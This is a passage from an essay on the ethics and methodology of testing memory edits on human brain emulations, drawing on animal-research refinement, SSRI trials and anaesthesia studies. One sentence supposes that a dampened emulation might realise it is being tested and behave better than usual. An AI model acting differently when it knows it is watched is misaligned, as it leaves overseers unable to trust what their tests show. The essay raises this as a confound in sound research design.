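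Testers who measured both could subtract one from the other to learn how much of the harm comes through mood. In the example where the edit adds 5 points, they would find that mood accounts for 4 of them. They might then repair the edit's effect on mood instead of abandoning the edit. But *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that the subtraction works only if the treatment (here, the edit) and the mediator (mood) do not interact and nothing else confounds the link between mediator and outcome.

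A company planning such a repair would want to know a third quantity, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect. This is the effect the edit would have if each person's mood stayed as it would have been without the edit, including on ordinary bad days. A test that holds everyone's mood at the same level does not measure this. Trials on people cannot measure it directly, because researchers would have to observe the same person both with and without the treatment. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* therefore says that experiments can test controlled direct effects but not natural effects.

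Emulations might remove the obstacle. Testers could record an unedited copy's mood hour by hour, start a variant from the same snapshot and impose the recorded mood on it. This would require very precise control over mood. The imposed mood might also not fit the variant's situation, because a variant that makes different choices will have different experiences. It might feel cheerful during a quarrel that the unedited copy never had.

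### Interactions

Dampening can also mislead when the edit doesn't affect mood. Suppose edited and unedited copies work in the same unpleasant office, which lowers everyone's mood by 3 points. The lower mood doesn't make unedited copies treat strangers any worse. The edit raises a copy's willingness to harm by 2 points when it is calm, plus 1 point for every point its mood has fallen. Edited copies therefore score 5 points higher than unedited copies in the office, but only 2 points higher if dampening prevents the drop in mood. This is called an interaction, because the size of the edit's effect depends on mood, which dampening changes.

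The formula for the total effect then needs another term. Let m be the variant's mood, measured from the level at which dampening would hold it, and h the change in the edit's effect for each point of mood. The total effect is

c + ab + hm

In the office, c = 2, a = 0, h = −1 and m = −3, so c + ab + hm = 5. Full dampening removes both ab and hm, leaving only 2. If an edit lowered mood and also acted more strongly when mood was low, dampening would remove part of its effect through each term.

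Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and whom the drug helps only if there is aspirin in the body. The drug appears useless if researchers hold aspirin at zero, but works if they hold it at an effective dose. When such interactions exist, there is no single controlled direct effect, so researchers have to hold the mediator, here aspirin, at a level that matches the conditions they want to know about. Testers who dampened suffering by choosing a calm, contented mood, because it was kindest, would learn how the edit acts in calm, contented people.

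Better housing causes a similar problem in stroke research. *The IMPROVE Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for studying stroke in animals, discuss "super-enriched" cages with several levels, changing toys, running wheels and hidden treats. A meta-analysis of rodent studies found that such cages improve recovery after a stroke. A laboratory can deal with this by giving every group the same cages. But the guidelines also warn that the cages may strengthen the effect of treatments meant to restore brain function, and equal housing does not prevent that. A drug might look effective in rats housed this way and then do little for a patient who spends the day in a chair. Some stroke researchers defend restricting such comforts on the grounds that many patients are sedentary, so animals in plainer cages better match the condition being studied.

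Rodriguez and colleagues found that buprenorphine's effect on infected mice depended on the disease. After mice inhaled the bacterium that causes melioidosis, more of it reached the spleen in those on the drug. In mice with plague, the drug made less difference. The researchers want laboratories to consider bridging studies, which compare results with and without the drug, and to weigh drawbacks and benefits before giving pain relief. Laboratories would then have to justify giving relief rather than withholding it. That is understandable in a laboratory that needs sound data on vaccines and treatments for deadly infections, but its untreated control mice all die or become so ill that staff kill them, so they suffer from any delay in providing relief.

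A four-group comparison like the one for the growth factor would show whether dampening alters the edit's effect, but not why, since a blocked path and an interaction both make the effect in the table smaller. The moods of the undampened copies help distinguish the two explanations. If the variants' mood is lower than their twins', the edit may be working through mood. If both groups are equally gloomy and only the variants behave worse, an interaction is more likely. Both explanations may also apply to the same edit.

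### The cost of a weaker signal

Milder dampening would leave part of the path through mood open. If it lets through a fraction k of every change in mood and there is no interaction, the test measures c + kab. If k is 0.5, the edit that adds 5 points in ordinary life would add 3 in the test.

Suppose instead that the whole effect comes from the change in mood, so that c = 0. The test then shows exactly half the true effect, and testers who know this can double the result. That also doubles the random error, so they must run more copies to be as sure as before. Each copy suffers less, but there are more of them, and no published work seems to have calculated the net effect on suffering for emulations. The calculation below is original and applies a standard sample-size formula to invented cases.

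Runs give different scores even when their copies carry the same edit, because they meet different events and because a finite set of moral dilemmas measures judgement imperfectly. Call the standard deviation of these differences the noise. With n edited runs and n unedited ones, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of the noise times √(2/n). To have 80 percent power at a two-sided error rate of 5 percent, the test needs an effect about 2.8 standard errors in size, of which 1.96 come from the error rate and 0.84 from the power. Solving for n gives

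n = 2 × 2.8² × (noise/effect)² ≈ 15.7 × (noise/effect)²

Detecting an effect half as large as the noise requires 63 edited runs and as many unedited ones. If dampening halves the effect while the noise stays the same, the test needs four times as many runs, about 252 of each kind. Suppose an edited mind experiences 1 unit of distress per run without dampening and half a unit with it. Dampening then doubles the total distress across the edited runs, from 63 units to 126, even though each run is less distressing.

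The laboratory could keep to 63 edited runs and accept the weaker signal. That would halve the total distress to 31.5 units, but power would fall from 80 percent to about 29 percent, so the test would miss the harmful change about seven times out of ten. Many people might then adopt the edit because the laboratory reported "no significant effect". It would be inaccurate to call this refinement, which *Toward a common interpretation of the 3Rs principles in animal research* describes as reducing suffering to the least possible amount "without compromising scientific gain".

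### When dampening lowers the total

Whether dampening reduces total suffering depends on how fast the signal fades compared with the distress. Let k again be the fraction of affect that dampening lets through. Suppose the signal shrinks in proportion to k^p and the badness of one run's distress in proportion to k^q. The number of runs rises as 1/k^(2p), so total badness changes in proportion to

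k^(q − 2p)

Because k is less than 1, this falls only if q is greater than 2p. The table shows some examples of half-strength dampening for a test that would otherwise need 63 edited runs and cause 63 units of badness.

| p | q | Signal left | Badness left per run | Edited runs needed | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 63 | 31.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 50% | 126 | 63 |
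| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 252 | 126 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 252 | 63 |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 252 | 31.5 |

Dampening is clearly worthwhile when the distress has no effect on the outcome (p = 0), as would usually be true of fear of the laboratory. When the outcome depends wholly on the mood being dampened (p = 1), dampening is worthwhile only if badness falls faster than the square of k. In that case, the number of runs needed grows without limit as k approaches zero, and full dampening leaves no signal for any number of runs to detect.

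The exponents are simplifications. A real signal might change little under mild dampening and then drop sharply under stronger dampening, and nobody has measured either exponent in an emulation. The calculation also makes three assumptions that need defending: that noise stays constant, that badness depends on intensity according to the exponent q, and that distress can be added up across copies.

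The assumption about noise is probably too pessimistic, since relieving distress can make data less variable. *The interplay between replacement, reduction and refinement* (de Boo, Rennie and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of telemetry. An implant transmits measurements so that nobody has to handle the animal, and the less variable data may let a laboratory use fewer animals. Dampening might likewise reduce mood swings that add noise to an emulation's choices. If half the variance in scores came from such swings and half from the imperfect dilemmas, halving the swings would reduce the number of edited runs needed from 252 to 157. Total distress would then be 25 percent higher than without dampening, instead of 100 percent higher. If all the noise shrank as much as the signal did, the laboratory would need no extra runs and dampening would halve total distress.

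The value of q depends on whether intense suffering is disproportionately bad. Many people would rather have two hours of moderate pain than one hour of pain twice as strong, which suggests that q is greater than 1. How much greater depends partly on moral judgement and partly on how distress is measured, because "half the distress" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero and equal steps. If the distress scale already reflects how bad each level is, q is 1 by definition. A result that changes from harmful to beneficial when q moves from 1.9 to 2.1 is too fragile to trust.

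A formula with a single exponent may also fail to match how people weigh distress. It multiplies the badness by the same factor whether every copy's distress rises from 1 to 2 on a ten-point scale or from 4 to 8, because both changes double the distress. Yet someone might accept the rise from 1 to 2 to avoid three-quarters of the runs, and refuse the rise from 4 to 8 no matter how many runs it avoided.

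### Fewer copies or gentler runs

When signal and badness are both proportional to distress, minimising total distress across copies favours giving less relief, and even amplifying distress beyond its natural level. If testers could double each variant's distress and double the signal with it, they would need only 16 edited runs, and total distress would fall from 63 units to 32. Hardly anyone would consider it humane to torment 16 people deliberately. A sensible rule therefore has to limit what any one copy undergoes as well as count the total, much as the European Directive limits the severity of animal procedures.

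In animal research, refinement can conflict with reduction even when it leaves the data unchanged. De Boo and colleagues give the example of keeping a companion with an animal during a procedure. The companion can calm the test animal considerably, but it also goes through handling and separation from its group, so twice as many animals experience some stress. This reduces total distress only if the companion suffers less than the test animal is spared. Conversely, telemetry allows a laboratory to use fewer animals, but the implant requires extensive surgery, and a small animal then has to carry a relatively heavy transmitter.

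De Boo and colleagues found no legal guidance on which principle should come first. Some national guidelines put refinement ahead of reduction, on the ground that each individual's experience matters more than the number of individuals used. For the memory edit, such a rule would favour 252 dampened variants over 63 undampened ones, even though the total distress is twice as high. The researchers do not treat this priority as absolute. They suggest that reduction might be more acceptable when a little extra discomfort spares a large number of animals, and admit that balancing numbers against individual suffering is rather subjective. They also criticize review committees' methods because these consider each principle separately. A committee that asked only whether the dampened runs were gentle, and then whether the laboratory used no more of them than it needed, could answer yes to both without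 noticing that total distress had doubled.

Louis-Maerten, Rodriguez Perez and colleagues (2024) write in *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* that Russell and Burch thought of suffering as a measurable quantity and cared about both how much each animal suffered and the total. Louis-Maerten and colleagues discuss an experiment that could take blood once from each of 160 mice or four times from each of 40. Both designs involve 160 blood draws, so the number of procedures gives no reason to prefer either. If repeated draws bring the 40 mice to an unacceptable state, using fewer mice no longer counts as reduction in the proper sense. This suggests comparing edit tests by first ruling out any design that makes a single copy suffer too much, then choosing the one with the lowest total suffering from the rest. The 63 undampened runs would be preferable to the 252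 dampened ones if 1 unit of distress were mild gloom, but not if it were despair.

Some philosophers doubt that two copies having exactly the same experience suffer twice as much as one. That doubt doesn't justify running additional copies from one snapshot. An exact repetition gives the testers no new information, so additional runs help average out the noise only if they differ. Copies that live through different events have different experiences, and the doubt doesn't apply to them.

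The sum also leaves out harms that do not depend on mood. Louis-Maerten and colleagues argue that killing an animal for an experiment harms it even when the killing is painless, and the same might be true of ending a copy's run. Suppose ending a run is as bad as half a unit of distress. The undampened test then causes 94.5 units of harm among the variants (63 runs at 1.5 units each), and the dampened test causes 252 (252 runs at 1 unit each). The dampened test's total is now nearly 2.7 times as high as the undampened test's, instead of twice as high. Storing the copies instead of deleting them might reduce this additional harm, but dampening would leave the laboratory with four times as many edited people to look after.

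## Dampening emotion and pain

Sandberg has proposed giving emulated laboratory animals virtual painkillers. A real painkiller travels through the body and acts wherever there is a suitable receptor. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he explains that testers of an emulation could "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain", which might work far better than any drug. He thinks the knowledge needed to build a brain capable of suffering should also be enough to bypass its pain centres.

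Engineers might copy a brain from a scan without understanding what most of its circuits do. But blocking bodily pain may not take much understanding. The emulation's body is virtual, and engineers write the software that connects it to the brain. They could delete the signals from a burned virtual hand before the brain received them. This would not help with pain that starts in the brain.

Sandberg also suggested to Live Science that engineers might leave pain systems out of the simulation altogether. For testing an edit, this is worse than a virtual painkiller, which testers can switch on when something is about to hurt and switch off afterwards. A copy without pain systems would differ from the volunteer from the start, so testers would be trying the memory edit on someone who already had another, probably larger, edit.

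Emulation also makes it easier to look for side effects. Testers could start two copies from one snapshot in surroundings where nothing hurts, and give only one the painkiller. If the software is deterministic and both copies receive the same inputs, any difference between them must be a side effect, since there is no pain to relieve. This test would reveal the software equivalent of drowsiness or nausea, but not side effects that occur only during pain.

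The main weakness of the proposal is that it deals with only one kind of suffering, as Ars Technica's reporter points out. Bradley and Saad's fictional Emma suffers partly from painful memories and the strain of being confused and mentally impaired. These don't depend on signals from an injured body, and neither does the low mood that the memory edit may cause. Six subjective weeks of office work would involve few physical injuries, so a virtual painkiller could work perfectly and still leave most of the distress in place.

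### Pain, unpleasantness and mood

Testers who want to go further could let the mind register pain without finding it unpleasant, or flatten its mood in general. Either change might alter how the mind works, depending on what unpleasantness does.

Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, distinguishes being informed of damage from feeling it. A gamer can watch a character's health gauge fall without feeling pain, because the gauge has little connection to the gamer's own body. If somebody wired the gauge to the gamer's vital organs, losing points would hurt. A self-driving car wired in a similar way might feel pain when it drifts out of its lane, whereas an ordinary one only registers the error. On this view, a mind could in principle be informed of damage without feeling pain.

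Some people seem to detect harmful stimuli without suffering from them. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) describes two forms of a disorder called pain asymbolia. People with one form show no outward sign of pain and typically giggle when pinched or pricked. People with the other form show the usual signs but don't suffer from the pain. In both forms, the nerve endings that detect harmful stimuli work normally. The paper is about machine consciousness, so it is only a secondary source on the neurology, and it doesn't report how well these people reason or choose.

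According to Inverse's *Painkillers*, Scherrer and Schnitzer produced something similar in mice. They found cells that became active whenever a stimulus bothered the animals, and temporarily disabled those cells. The mice still pulled their paws away from pinpricks and water droplets, but more calmly. They kept their withdrawal reflex, which is the same reflex that pulls a cook's hand off a hot stove before the cook has time to think about the pain.

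These cases suggest that the unpleasantness of pain can be separated from detecting harm and from reflexes. Neither case shows that it can be separated from judgement, because pulling a paw away from a pin takes very little judgement. The cases also make it harder to check whether a dampener is working. Someone with the second form of asymbolia looks hurt but isn't suffering, so testers who relied on grimaces and cries could misjudge an emulation's state. It would be better to ask the emulation whether it is in pain. Sandberg told Live Science that philosophically relevant evidence about suffering in software might have to wait for a human emulation that could answer such questions.

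Mood is harder to isolate than pain because no particular input carries it. Edelman reviews a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. In one version, feeling good or bad corresponds to the rate at which the brain expects those errors to shrink, and the brain uses this rate to decide whether to keep its current policy. If that is right, mood is part of how the mind makes decisions, and an engineer who held it steady would be interfering with that process. If mood only reflects the results of decision-making, dampening it would leave choices unchanged. Nobody has settled which view is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between kinds of feeling.

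A philosophical argument suggests that dampening a mind's pain must change how it functions to some degree. Saad and Bradley's earlier proposal, *Digital Suffering*, would have developers create only digital minds whose experiences they could infer from how the minds function, then monitor them and keep them out of states with the functional markers of suffering. The proposal relies on a "dancing qualia" argument. If somebody were switched back and forth between two brain circuits that work identically but supposedly produce different experiences, their experience would change at every switch, yet they could never notice, because everything involved in noticing would work as before. People who find this absurd conclude that minds that function identically have the same experiences.

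If an emulation's suffering depends only on how it functions, any dampener that reduces the suffering must also change the functioning in a way that a sufficiently thorough test could detect. This change would ruin a memory test only if it affected the outcomes that the testers measure. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Three weeks on an antidepressant

Drug trials in healthy people give some idea of how closely feeling and valuation are connected. Depressed patients who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressants, often report emotional blunting. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave the SSRI escitalopram to healthy volunteers to see how it affected their thinking.

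Thirty-two volunteers took 20 milligrams a day and 34 took a placebo, for 26 days on average. The groups were similar in age, sex and IQ, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers collecting the data knew who was taking what. At the end, everyone did a long series of tests. Some measured "cold" cognition, such as memory, attention and the ability to stop an action already under way. Others measured "hot" cognition, which involves emotion or social judgement, with tasks that included gambling, recognizing emotions and judging moral situations.

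The differences appeared in two tasks that involved learning from rewards. In one, volunteers made a choice that led, through a second stage, to a reward or to nothing. People usually repeat a choice that has just been rewarded, and the escitalopram group did so less often than the placebo group. Both groups took the task's structure into account equally well. In the other, the better option changed partway through and volunteers had to notice. Error counts did not differ significantly, but a statistical model of the sequence of choices suggested that the escitalopram group had lower reinforcement sensitivity. This evidence is weaker because it depends on the model and the researchers used a 90 percent interval, which is less demanding than the usual 95 percent.

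Reinforcement sensitivity is the strength with which learned values steer choices. It differs from how fast somebody learns. In a standard model, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − B)))

where A and B are the values that the person has learned to expect from each option, and s is the sensitivity. Suppose A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.3. With s = 5, the person chooses A about 88 percent of the time. With s = 2.5, the figure falls to 73 percent, although the person knows just as well which option is better. These numbers are invented, but the trial found this pattern: lower sensitivity in the escitalopram group, with no detectable change in the speed of learning.

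Langley and colleagues suggest that lower sensitivity may reflect the blunting that patients describe, but the trial does not establish this. Among the questionnaires that volunteers answered both before and during treatment, the only significant difference reported was in sexual functioning. So the drug apparently changed how rewards influenced choices without a matching change in reported mood. It may have altered valuation directly rather than through feeling. That would be just as bad for testers choosing a dampener, because the dampener would still change what they were trying to measure.

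A second paper on the same trial, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covers a task that 64 of the volunteers did in a brain scanner. They chose between abstract pictures, some of which tended to win money and others to lose it. The escitalopram group learned less from losses, whereas in the earlier task both groups had learned from punishment at the same rate. This difference suggests that the effect depends on the task. Because the same people took part, the second paper is not an independent replication.

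In other studies, even the direction of the effect differs. Langley and colleagues cite one in which a week on an SSRI increased learning from punishment and reduced learning from reward, and another in which two weeks improved both. Raising serotonin in rats made them less sensitive to negative feedback and more sensitive to reward. Doses, durations and tasks all varied. This literature therefore offers little support for assuming that dampening will bias a result in a known direction and subtracting the bias afterwards.

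The evidence on moral judgement is mixed as well. The 2023 paper lists earlier findings that single doses of SSRIs made healthy people more averse to harm in moral judgements, and that diets that lower serotonin also affected moral judgement. *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* cites a related finding that a single dose of citalopram made volunteers better at recognizing happy faces. If an emulation's dampener worked like those single doses, it could make every copy kinder than usual and partly hide any harmful change caused by the memory edit.

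The three-week trial found no significant difference in moral judgement or memory, but this is only partly reassuring because the trial was small. With groups of 32 and 34, a simple comparison has 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and correcting for many tests lowers that power. The trial would usually have missed a shift half that size, which would matter a great deal if thousands of copies carried it.

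A dampened emulation might also work out that someone was testing it and behave better than usual. About half of the volunteers on escitalopram thought they were taking it, compared with 16 percent of those on the placebo. An emulation might similarly notice the dampening if, for example, a quarrel failed to upset it.

### How blunting could pass for an effect of the edit

Lower reinforcement sensitivity can look exactly like a change in values. To see how, apply the same formula to moral choices. Suppose each copy can gain something by harming a stranger, and let r be its reluctance, meaning how much better it considers the harmless option. The probability that it does harm is then

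1 / (1 + e^(sr))

Unedited copies have a reluctance of 0.4, and the edit halves this to 0.2. Dampening does not change reluctance but halves the sensitivity s, from 5 to 2.5. All of these figures are invented.

| Copies | Harmful choices, undampened | Harmful choices, dampened |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 12% | 27% |
| Edited | 27% | 38% |
| Difference | 15 points | 11 points |

Dampening the unedited copies produces the same 27 percent rate of harmful choices as the edit does, because only the product of sensitivity and reluctance affects the choice. A laboratory that dampened only its edited variants could find a 15-point rise in harmful choices even if the edit had no effect on values, and it might abandon a harmless edit because of a side effect of the dampening.

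Dampening both groups doesn't solve the problem here, although it cancels any shift in scores that is equal in both. It reduces the difference between the groups from 15 points to 11, because blunted choices move towards an even split. Choices near an even split are also noisier. If each copy faced a single dilemma, the laboratory would need about 287 copies in each group for 80 percent power, compared with about 106 without dampening. The edit does not lower mood in this example, so the smaller difference is a case of interaction.

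To distinguish blunting from a change in values, testers could give the copies an unrelated learning task, such as choosing between pictures that win or lose small sums. Lower sensitivity should affect those choices too, but a loss of concern for strangers should not. However, sensitivity may vary from task to task, as the two analyses of the Copenhagen trial seem to show. The method could also mislead testers if the edit itself causes blunting, since that would be a real effect that users would experience too.

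### Whether a mind can function without suffering

Bradley and Saad consider whether Emma's developers could spare her pain by building her from the outset with a disabled pain centre. They reply that this would probably impair her ability to function, which would be bad for her and for anyone who hoped to benefit from her work. They support this only briefly, by comparing it to the difficulty of keeping people out of one psychological state while leaving the rest of their psychology intact, and of changing how a language model operates in only one narrow domain.

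The objection is strongest for a mind that still has to grow up. People learn from pain what to avoid, and Emma develops over millions of subjective years. A volunteer's emulation starts with an adult's memories and habits, so it already knows not to touch hot stoves. Pain also protects the body from injury, but testers can repair a virtual body or return to a snapshot. Switching off bodily pain for a few subjective weeks should therefore harm a copy much less than it would harm Emma. A longer run might be different, because people may gradually become careless if their mistakes never hurt.

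Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, argued that a conscious machine might keep the practical advantages of consciousness without suffering. They started from Metzinger's description of suffering as a state we do not want to experience if we have any choice. On his account, a conscious system suffers when it has a model of itself, has negative experiences, and mistakes the model for reality, so each condition suggests a way to prevent suffering.

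Agarwal and Edelman reject all three ways of reducing suffering. A system without a self-model would have no sense that its experiences were its own. One without negative experience would no longer prefer reaching its goals to missing them. A system aware that its experience was a model would have to attend to many layers of its own processing, which would slow it down and give it little useful information. Agarwal and Edelman propose instead that the system identify with bare awareness, as some experienced meditators report doing. Negative states would still occur and guide its behaviour, but it would not experience them as happening to it. To achieve this, engineers would make a signal for wakefulness more prominent in the machine's experience and train the machine to attend to that signal.

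Agarwal and Edelman's view offers little support for dampening. They consider complete dampening, which removes negative experience, unworkable for the same kind of reason as Bradley and Saad do. Their own method, which has a machine identify with bare awareness, would be a poor choice for the memory test even if it worked perfectly. They predict that such a machine would feel a deep sameness with all other conscious beings and become more sociable and ethical. Making every copy unusually kind would be welcome in many settings, but it would interfere with a test of whether an edit makes people willing to harm strangers.

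Edelman later turned against the argument. He and Agarwal had compared the machine's negative states to breathing, which goes on automatically whether or not anyone identifies with it. In 2022 he replied that breathing is impersonal only while nothing is wrong. When somebody begins to suffocate, the lack of air becomes conscious as panic, because routine control has failed and the person must act at once. He also argued that a self-model helps a mind learn from mistakes by assigning credit and blame. A system that treats every mistake as nobody's fault is, in his view, unlikely to learn much. He suggests that losing one's ego may work in a sheltered place such as a monastery, but less well in a crisis. He now considers separating consciousness from suffering extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, at least without drastically changing what the state feels like and how well it works.

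His evidence is mostly theoretical. It includes simulations in which agents motivated by alternating good and bad feelings did better than agents motivated by good feelings alone, but such agents are far simpler than people. Still, his claim about crises should worry testers most. A dampened copy might behave much like its undampened twin during an ordinary week at work, then respond quite differently when a colleague betrayed it. If the laboratory tested its dampener only on quiet days, it would conclude that the dampener was harmless and then use it in situations where it was not.

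### What each measurement would lose

Blocking bodily pain probably wouldn't affect the memory score much. Remembering digits doesn't require feeling pain, and pain could distract the copy. If the edit's users would often be in pain, testers could check that the gain persists during a few short, mild episodes of it. Flattening mood is a little riskier, even for a memory test. The Copenhagen trial found no significant effect on memory, but somebody who cares less about rewards may also try less hard on a dull test. Both edited and unedited copies would then score below their ability, and part of the measured gain might disappear.

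If testers flatten mood completely, they can't measure an edit's effect on it, because the reading will be whatever they set. They might still recover some information by using a dampener that works like a thermostat, adjusting itself to keep mood level. Just as a thermostat uses more fuel to keep a cold house warm, the dampener would have to work harder in a variant whose mood the edit was pushing down, and the testers could record how hard. With good calibration, they might learn that the edit lowers mood without any copy having to live through the low mood. Nobody has built such a device, and testers couldn't use it to learn how a person in that mood would treat others.

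Dampening does the most damage to values and judgement. A flattened copy keeps its memories and opinions, so it might still say that it cares about strangers but act on that opinion less. Its choices would also lack any influence that low mood normally has, which is the ab term in the formula for the total effect. Even removing only the unpleasantness of physical pain could change how a copy responds to a dilemma about injuring somebody. People may judge such an injury partly by imagining how it would feel, and a copy that no longer minds being hurt might imagine it wrongly. The studies of asymbolia and of calmer mice do not address this, so testers would have to measure moral choices with and without the painkiller before relying on it. For the memory edit, they could reasonably block bodily pain in every copy from the start, but should leave mood undampened in at least the runs that measure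 how copies treat strangers.

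## Anaesthetized minds and partial emulations

Testers could go further than dampening and avoid running a waking mind at all. They could anaesthetize the whole emulation, for example by imitating an anaesthetic's effect on the brain's receptors, or run only part of it, such as a patch of prefrontal cortex a few millimetres across. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the emulation feels nothing in either case. Not everyone would grant this. McKeown (2023) argues in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* that researchers can only guess whether lab-grown brain tissue suffers until they know what consciousness requires.

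### What testers could learn without waking anyone

Some faults, such as numerical instability, have nothing to do with experience. An emulation advances in small time steps, which may be too long if an edit speeds up a process in the brain. Suppose a neuron's voltage returns to rest with a time constant of 1 millisecond, and the time step is 0.25 milliseconds. With the simplest method of calculation, each step multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75, so the deviation shrinks toward zero. If an edit shortens the time constant to 0.1 milliseconds, the factor becomes 1 − 0.25/0.1 = −1.5. The deviation then changes sign at every step and grows to about 58 times its original size after ten steps. Shorter steps or a better method would fix the problem, and testers can find it in a few milliseconds of subjective time.

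Researchers could also look for seizure-like activity, in which excitation spreads faster than the brain can contain it. Suppose each spike (a neuron's electrical pulse) triggers R further spikes on average. A burst dies out after about 1/(1 − R) spikes if R is below 1, but can keep growing if R is above 1. If R is 0.9 in the waking brain, bursts average about 10 spikes, and an edit that raised R by 15 percent, to 1.035, could cause seizures.

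Anaesthesia might hide this. If the anaesthetic lowers R by 30 percent, bursts will average 2.7 spikes in the unedited copy and 3.6 in the variant. The variant looks slightly excitable but has no seizure until somebody wakes it. These figures are invented, but the problem is familiar from drug testing on anaesthetized brains.

Testers could avoid the anaesthetic by isolating a patch of cortex and leaving its neurons fully active. They could stimulate one pathway and record the response. They could also repeatedly activate two connected neurons together and measure how much the connection strengthens. This would show whether the edit had changed a local learning rule, which determines how a connection changes in response to the activity and chemicals around it. For the memory edit, they could check whether dopamine lasts longer in the patch, as intended, and perhaps whether the neurons hold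 a pattern of activity longer after the input stops.

An isolated patch still needs input, because in a whole brain most of its signals come from elsewhere. Testers might record everything that enters the patch during one ordinary waking run of an unedited copy, then replay the recording into edited patches as often as they liked. But the recording can't react to the patch's output. In a whole brain, a change in that output would alter what other regions sent back, so the test could miss a seizure that depends on this loop. The patch might also have a seizure that the rest of the brain would have prevented.

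### Why mood and judgement are out of reach

An anaesthetized emulation can't report its mood or make the choices that would reveal its judgement. An emulated patch of cortex doesn't interact with people, so it can't show whether an edited person would harm a stranger. Running either for six subjective weeks would not help, because the changes that matter may develop through a person's experiences in that time, such as quarrels, setbacks and bad nights.

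Before testers could treat activity in some small region as an early sign of low mood, they would have to observe it in copies that were awake and could describe how they felt. McKeown points out a related problem with organoids, pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. He writes that a stress response is limited or unreliable without sense organs and a body, because it doesn't reproduce what happens when an animal meets something unpleasant in its surroundings.

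Researchers can make organoids more realistic by joining several together, such as brain tissue and light-sensitive retinal tissue. McKeown expects this work to produce better models of disease and, eventually, organoids with some capacity for suffering. He would accept that risk to get new treatments. Partial emulations probably face the same trade-off. Testers could add the regions involved in emotion, then memory, then a body and a social life. Each addition would bring them closer to observing mood, but would also make it harder to maintain that the emulation has no moods that could involve suffering.

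### Anaesthesia changes simple responses too

Even for simple questions, an anaesthetized brain can be a misleading stand-in for a waking one. Neurons receive excitatory signals, which make them more likely to fire, and inhibitory signals, which make them less likely to. Haider, Häusser and Carandini (2012), in *Inhibition dominates sensory responses in the awake cortex*, compared the two kinds of signal in the visual cortex of mice. Under anaesthesia, inhibition rose and fell with excitation and responded to the same parts of the visual field. In awake mice, inhibition was much stronger than excitation and responded to a far wider area, which kept activity from spreading and persisting. According to Haider and colleagues, all earlier recordings of this sort from the visual cortex had used anaesthetized animals, so neuroscientists had been missing a basic feature of the waking cortex.

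Anaesthesia may also have hidden the effect of an intervention in *Visual Processing by Calretinin Expressing Inhibitory Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, in which researchers used laser light to switch on one class of inhibitory neuron while mice viewed patterns. In anaesthetized mice, this reduced the cortex's response by 2.8 percent on average, which was not statistically significant. In waking mice, the reduction was 6.8 percent and highly significant. If the researchers had tested only anaesthetized mice, they might have concluded that these neurons had no effect. However, they recorded 35 cells under anaesthesia and 77 in waking mice, so the test under anaesthesia was also less sensitive. The difference between the two states narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so anaesthesia may not be the explanation.

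*Stimulus relevance modulates contrast adaptation in visual cortex* offers a cleaner comparison, because the researchers recorded the same neurons while the mice were awake and while they were anaesthetized. When the mice were shown a moving pattern of stripes for a sustained period, the neurons' responses faded under anaesthesia but increased when the mice were awake. Someone who had studied only the anaesthetized mice would have predicted the wrong direction of change in awake ones.

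All three experiments concern vision in mice, and an engineer might find a gentler way to switch off an emulation's consciousness than any existing drug. But any method would have to alter the brain's activity enough to end experience, so it would probably change ordinary responses too. Testers who measured a variant's responses under anaesthesia would need at least a brief, pleasant waking run to check whether the variant responds the same way when awake.

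### BrainEx

Researchers at Yale have already tried to keep large brains biologically active but not aware. For *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) used about 300 brains from pigs slaughtered for food, so no animal died for the study. They used most of the brains to develop the method and treated 32 with the finished version. Four hours after death, they connected each brain's arteries to a system called BrainEx. For six hours it pumped an oxygen-carrying blood substitute through the brain, which they gradually warmed to body temperature. The fluid contained drugs that stop neurons from firing and compounds that protect cells.

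The treated brains consumed oxygen and glucose, kept their structure, and lost fewer cells than untreated brains. Their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a molecule from bacteria. When the researchers cut slices from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and washed out the blockers, every neuron they recorded fired when stimulated. Yet electrodes on the surface of the whole brains showed a flat line throughout.

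Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* reports that the team added the blockers to help cells recover, not to prevent awareness. An active brain needs much more energy, and firing can damage neurons. To guard against awareness, the team monitored the brains' electrical activity continuously and was ready to give anaesthetics and cool the brain if organized activity appeared. No such activity appeared. The surgery had also cut the nerves that could have carried pain signals to the brain. According to Medical Xpress (2019), everyone had agreed beforehand that experiments with revived global activity could not go ahead without clear ethical standards and institutional oversight.

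The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who was not an author of the paper, told Scientific American that the flat line implied a complete absence of consciousness. The flat line is much weaker evidence about what the brains could have done under other conditions. Four hours without blood might have damaged them too badly for organized activity to return, or six hours might have been too short for it to return. The blockers might also have suppressed activity that would otherwise have come back. The co-lead author Stefano Daniele said "we didn't run those experiments" when asked what would have happened without the blockers.

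This gap did little harm to the study, because Vrselja and colleagues were asking about cells, circulation and metabolism, which they could study in a silent brain. A similar test of the memory edit would show that the edited neurons were healthy and could fire, but not how the edited person behaved, which is what testers would most need to know.

### After the pig brains

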